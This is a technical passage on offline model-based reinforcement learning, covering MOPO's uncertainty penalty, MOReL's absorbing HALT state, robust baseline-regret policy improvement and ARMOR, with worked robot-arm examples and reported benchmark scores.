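J(π′) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − (γ/(1−γ)) × (discounted sum of u along rollouts of π′ in the model)

Subtracting (γ/(1−γ))u from every predicted reward builds the penalty into the return, so an ordinary search algorithm can maximise the lower bound. Yu and colleagues use MBPO for this.

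At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99u. Suppose u is 0.001 on slow movements and 0.1 on fast swings, matching the errors in the earlier example. The penalty is then 0.099 for a slow step and 9.9 for a fast one. The model predicts a return of 42 for the current policy, which only moves slowly, and 74 for a policy that begins with a few fast steps.

| Fast steps at the start | Predicted return | Penalty | Guaranteed return |
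|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current policy) | 42 | 9.9 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 74 | 29.4 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 74 | 39.0 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 74 | 48.5 | 25.5 |

The current policy really earns 40, so a policy with two fast steps is certain to improve on it. The search rejects a policy with four. But if the only alternative to the current policy has three fast steps, the search chooses it, because its guaranteed return is 35.0 and the current policy's is 32.1. The arm could then earn 5 less than it does now. Yu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy falls short of any other policy by at most twice that other policy's penalty. They infer that it should do at least as well as the data-collecting policy, whose penalty ought to be small. In this example, twice that penalty is 19.8, so the bound still allows a large loss. An engineer who knows the current policy's return can avoid this risk by rejecting any policy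 whose guaranteed return is below 40.

### Ending the rollout

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, divide all pairs of states and actions into known and unknown ones. A pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most a threshold, τ. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, the model sends the agent to an absorbing state called HALT, which it never leaves and where it earns the lowest possible reward at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, that reward is 0. If the model's starting states are correct, the return in this altered model, Ĵ_H, satisfies

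J(π′) ≥ Ĵ_H(π′) − γτ/(1−γ)²

The subtracted term is the simulation lemma's bound, restricted to known state-action pairs. It equals 9.9 when τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99. The uncertainty estimate now only has to separate known pairs from unknown ones, not measure the error on each pair.

Sorting swings into known and unknown makes MOReL stricter than MOPO about brief risks. If fast swings are unknown, a single fast step at the start reduces the predicted return from 74 to almost nothing, even if the arm slows down immediately afterward. Yu and colleagues describe this difference as a potential advantage of MOPO's penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

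The absorbing state, HALT, can lower a good policy's return more when the policy needs an unknown step earlier. If the best policy reaches one at step 20, HALT can lower its return by up to 82, compared with up to 13 at step 200. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this kind of loss when the data lack actions that the best policy takes.

The MOReL paper also proves that, in an environment with finitely many states, MOReL's shortfall against the data-collecting policy shrinks to the planner's search error as the data grow. The proof needs a number of recorded runs proportional to 1/p², where p is the discounted probability of the rarest state-action pair that the data-collecting policy visits. If p is 0.001, 1/p² is a million, and the remaining factors multiply that number. Like MOReL, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*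 (2026) ends rollouts in an absorbing state, and it sets the reward there to 0.

### Results against the data-collecting policy

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots, with the equivalent of a million recorded steps for each robot. A partly trained policy collected the data.

| Robot | Data-collecting policy (approximate) | Best earlier offline method | MOReL | MOReL, data from an untrained policy |
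|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 2,774 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| Running cheetah | 4,000 | 6,209 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Ant | 1,000 | 2,839 | 3,663 | 1,001 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,000 | 2,907 | 3,709 | 1,290 |

MOReL clearly outperformed the data-collecting policy on all four robots. The last column shows how much it depended on data from a reasonably good policy. Planning in the same kind of model without HALT often matched the earlier offline methods, but on three robots the return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, the return in the altered model never substantially exceeded the real return.

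Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with a policy cloned from the recordings, which is a rough stand-in for the policy that collected them. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, MOPO scored higher on 10 of 12 datasets. Its worst failure was on the hopping robot, with data that included runs of a fully trained policy. The cloned policy scored 111.9, MBPO without any penalty 56.0, and MOPO 23.7. So even with a penalty for uncertainty, searching for a better policy can produce one that performs far worse than a good policy already in the recordings. Kidambi and colleagues report 108.7 for MOReL on the same data, though.

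MOPO did best when the task differed from the one in the recordings. In one test, the recordings showed a cheetah learning to run, but the new reward favoured jumping. Under that reward, the recorded runs averaged −1,023 and the best scored 1,809. MOPO scored 4,017 and MBPO 2,971. When the ant had to run at an angle, MOPO scored 2,531 and MBPO 14. A method that only imitates the recordings can't find such behaviour.

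### Does the uncertainty estimate match the error?

MOPO's lower bound holds only if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere. In practice, u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed to be large enough, so they tune the penalty's weight. MOReL, in practice, labels a state-action pair unknown if the predictions of any two of its four networks differ by more than a tuned threshold. An engineer who can't run real trials can't check either setting before the policy is deployed.

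*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) introduced a method for four-legged robots that subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested that paper's released model on ten recorded episodes. Over 100-step rollouts, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it understated their size. If disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of the errors would be smaller than it, but only 16% were smaller one step ahead and 4.6% over 100 steps.

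To reach 68%, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger one step ahead and 42 times larger over 368 steps. A heavier penalty could make up for a constant factor, but not for one that grows along the rollout. MOPO's bound requires only that the penalty cover each single step's error, so the one-step shortfall is more relevant. The test covered one robot with one gait and did not train a policy, so the effect on real performance is unknown.

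The same model also predicts a standard deviation, as MOPO's networks do, but the released code doesn't use it in the penalty. The predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the error because of the training loss, which squares the distance between a sample from the predicted distribution and the recorded outcome. On average, this loss equals the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, so training pushes the variance towards zero. Yu and colleagues train their networks by maximum likelihood, which doesn't have this flaw.

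Disagreement between the networks predicts error less reliably in models that predict compressed camera images. For a robot pushing a block, Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and the error in physical position one step ahead. Over a long imagined rollout, the ranking decayed almost to chance. Berger and colleagues had found that imagined rollouts can drift back to familiar states where the networks agree, and MOReL's test would not stop such a rollout. If new data could be collected, running the policy would reveal that the model had overestimated its return.

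### Comparing two policies under the same model

Another approach replaces the uncertainty estimate with a set of models that all fit the data. Ordinary pessimism scores each policy by the lowest return that any of these models predicts, then picks the policy with the highest score. The chosen policy can perform worse than the current one when a different policy collected the data.

Suppose a factory's robot arm has squeezed cups firmly for years, but the only recordings come from another arm that always squeezed gently. Two models fit these recordings equally well. In model A, a firm squeeze holds the cup better, and in model B, it often cracks the cup.

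| Policy | Return in A | Return in B | Worst return | Worst gain over the firm squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm squeeze (in use) | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gentle squeeze | 30 | 30 | 30 | −10 |

Ordinary pessimism picks the gentle squeeze because its worst return is higher. If A is correct, the arm's return falls from 40 to 30. The comparative rule instead picks the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference policy π_ref, here the firm squeeze:

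maximise over π′: the minimum over models M of [J_M(π′) − J_M(π_ref)]

It keeps the firm squeeze. If B is correct, the arm misses a gain of 10, but it does no worse than before.

The rule chooses a policy at least as good as the reference if the reference is among the candidates and the real environment is among the models. The reference has a gain of 0 over itself in every model, so the largest worst-case gain is at least 0. The chosen policy's real gain is at least its worst-case gain, so J(π′) ≥ J(π_ref). Unlike the earlier comparative condition for small steps, this guarantee doesn't depend on the policy's distance from the reference. It also doesn't require the reference to have collected any of the data.

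Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, contrast this rule with a common safety test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst return beats the reference's best return. Those two returns can come from different models. Suppose the example included a third policy, a firm squeeze with a shorter route to the shelf, which earns 46 in model A and 24 in model B. The test rejects it because its worst return, 24, is less than the reference's best, 40. The comparative rule accepts it because it beats the reference by 6 in model A and by 4 in model B.

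If all the models agree on the reference policy's return, subtracting that return doesn't change how policies rank, so the comparative rule and ordinary pessimism pick the same policy. The models nearly agree when the reference policy collected plenty of data. The comparative rule matters most when the data barely cover some of what the reference policy does.

Petrik and colleagues also show that sometimes only choosing randomly between actions guarantees a gain. In their example with two models, one action gains 1 in the first model and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse. Choosing each action half the time gains an average of 0.5 in both. They then bound the shortfall from the best possible policy. If the model's summed error averages 0.0001 along both the best policy and the reference policy, the shortfall is at most about 2 at γ = 0.99.

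Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard, because the same model determines the returns of both that policy and the reference. Petrik and colleagues' approximation assumes that the model makes no errors on the reference's own actions, so standard methods can solve the resulting problem quickly. The guarantee depends on that assumption. On a small simulated problem about customers using a website, the approximation improved on the reference even with few samples, while planning directly in the fitted model could do much worse than the reference.

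### The comparative rule with neural networks

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to neural networks in a method called ARMOR. Its set contains every model that fits the recorded data within a chosen margin of the best-fitting one. Widening the margin adds models and can lower the guaranteed gain, but never below 0. If the margin is too narrow, the set can exclude the real environment, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

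No computer can check every network in such a set, so ARMOR trains one model against the policy. It updates the model to lower the policy's predicted gain over the reference while keeping the model close to the recorded data, and it updates the policy to raise that gain. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if training doesn't come close to the worst model in the set.

ARMOR was tested on 14 datasets with a reference policy that was cloned from an expert's data and took actions missing from the recordings. ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 and better on five. The standard for "no worse" was lenient, since the confidence intervals only had to overlap. But on 12 of the datasets, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned from the recordings alone, so being able to fall back on the reference helped a lot.

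The rule can also keep the reference policy when a better one exists. If the reference is the best policy in even one of the models that fit the data, no other policy can gain on it in that model, so none has a positive worst-case gain. If the two policies in the table are the only options, the rule keeps the firm squeeze because it is best in model A. Bhardwaj and colleagues find that, for the same reason, rerunning ARMOR with its own result as the reference brings no further improvement.

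### Offline training in large world models

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that ARMOR should be practical with large world models because it needs only one, whereas an ensemble would take too much compute. *World4RL* (2025) uses such a model with fixed data, improving a pre-trained robot policy by reinforcement learning inside a diffusion model, a network that generates predictions by gradually removing noise. The data for each task were 50 expert demonstrations, 150 runs of a cloned policy and 30 runs of random actions.

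*World4RL* reports especially large gains over imitation learning and the best overall results among the methods that use world models. The offline methods without a world model did not get the 30 random runs, so the comparison with them is less even. By contrast, the two replacement policies that Crosby and colleagues trained on a robot's fixed recordings did far worse than the original policy.

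Ni and colleagues go further and subtract no penalty for uncertainty. They rely on an ensemble of 100 networks and end their long rollouts when disagreement passes a threshold. They argue that a small ensemble is inadequate because errors compound.
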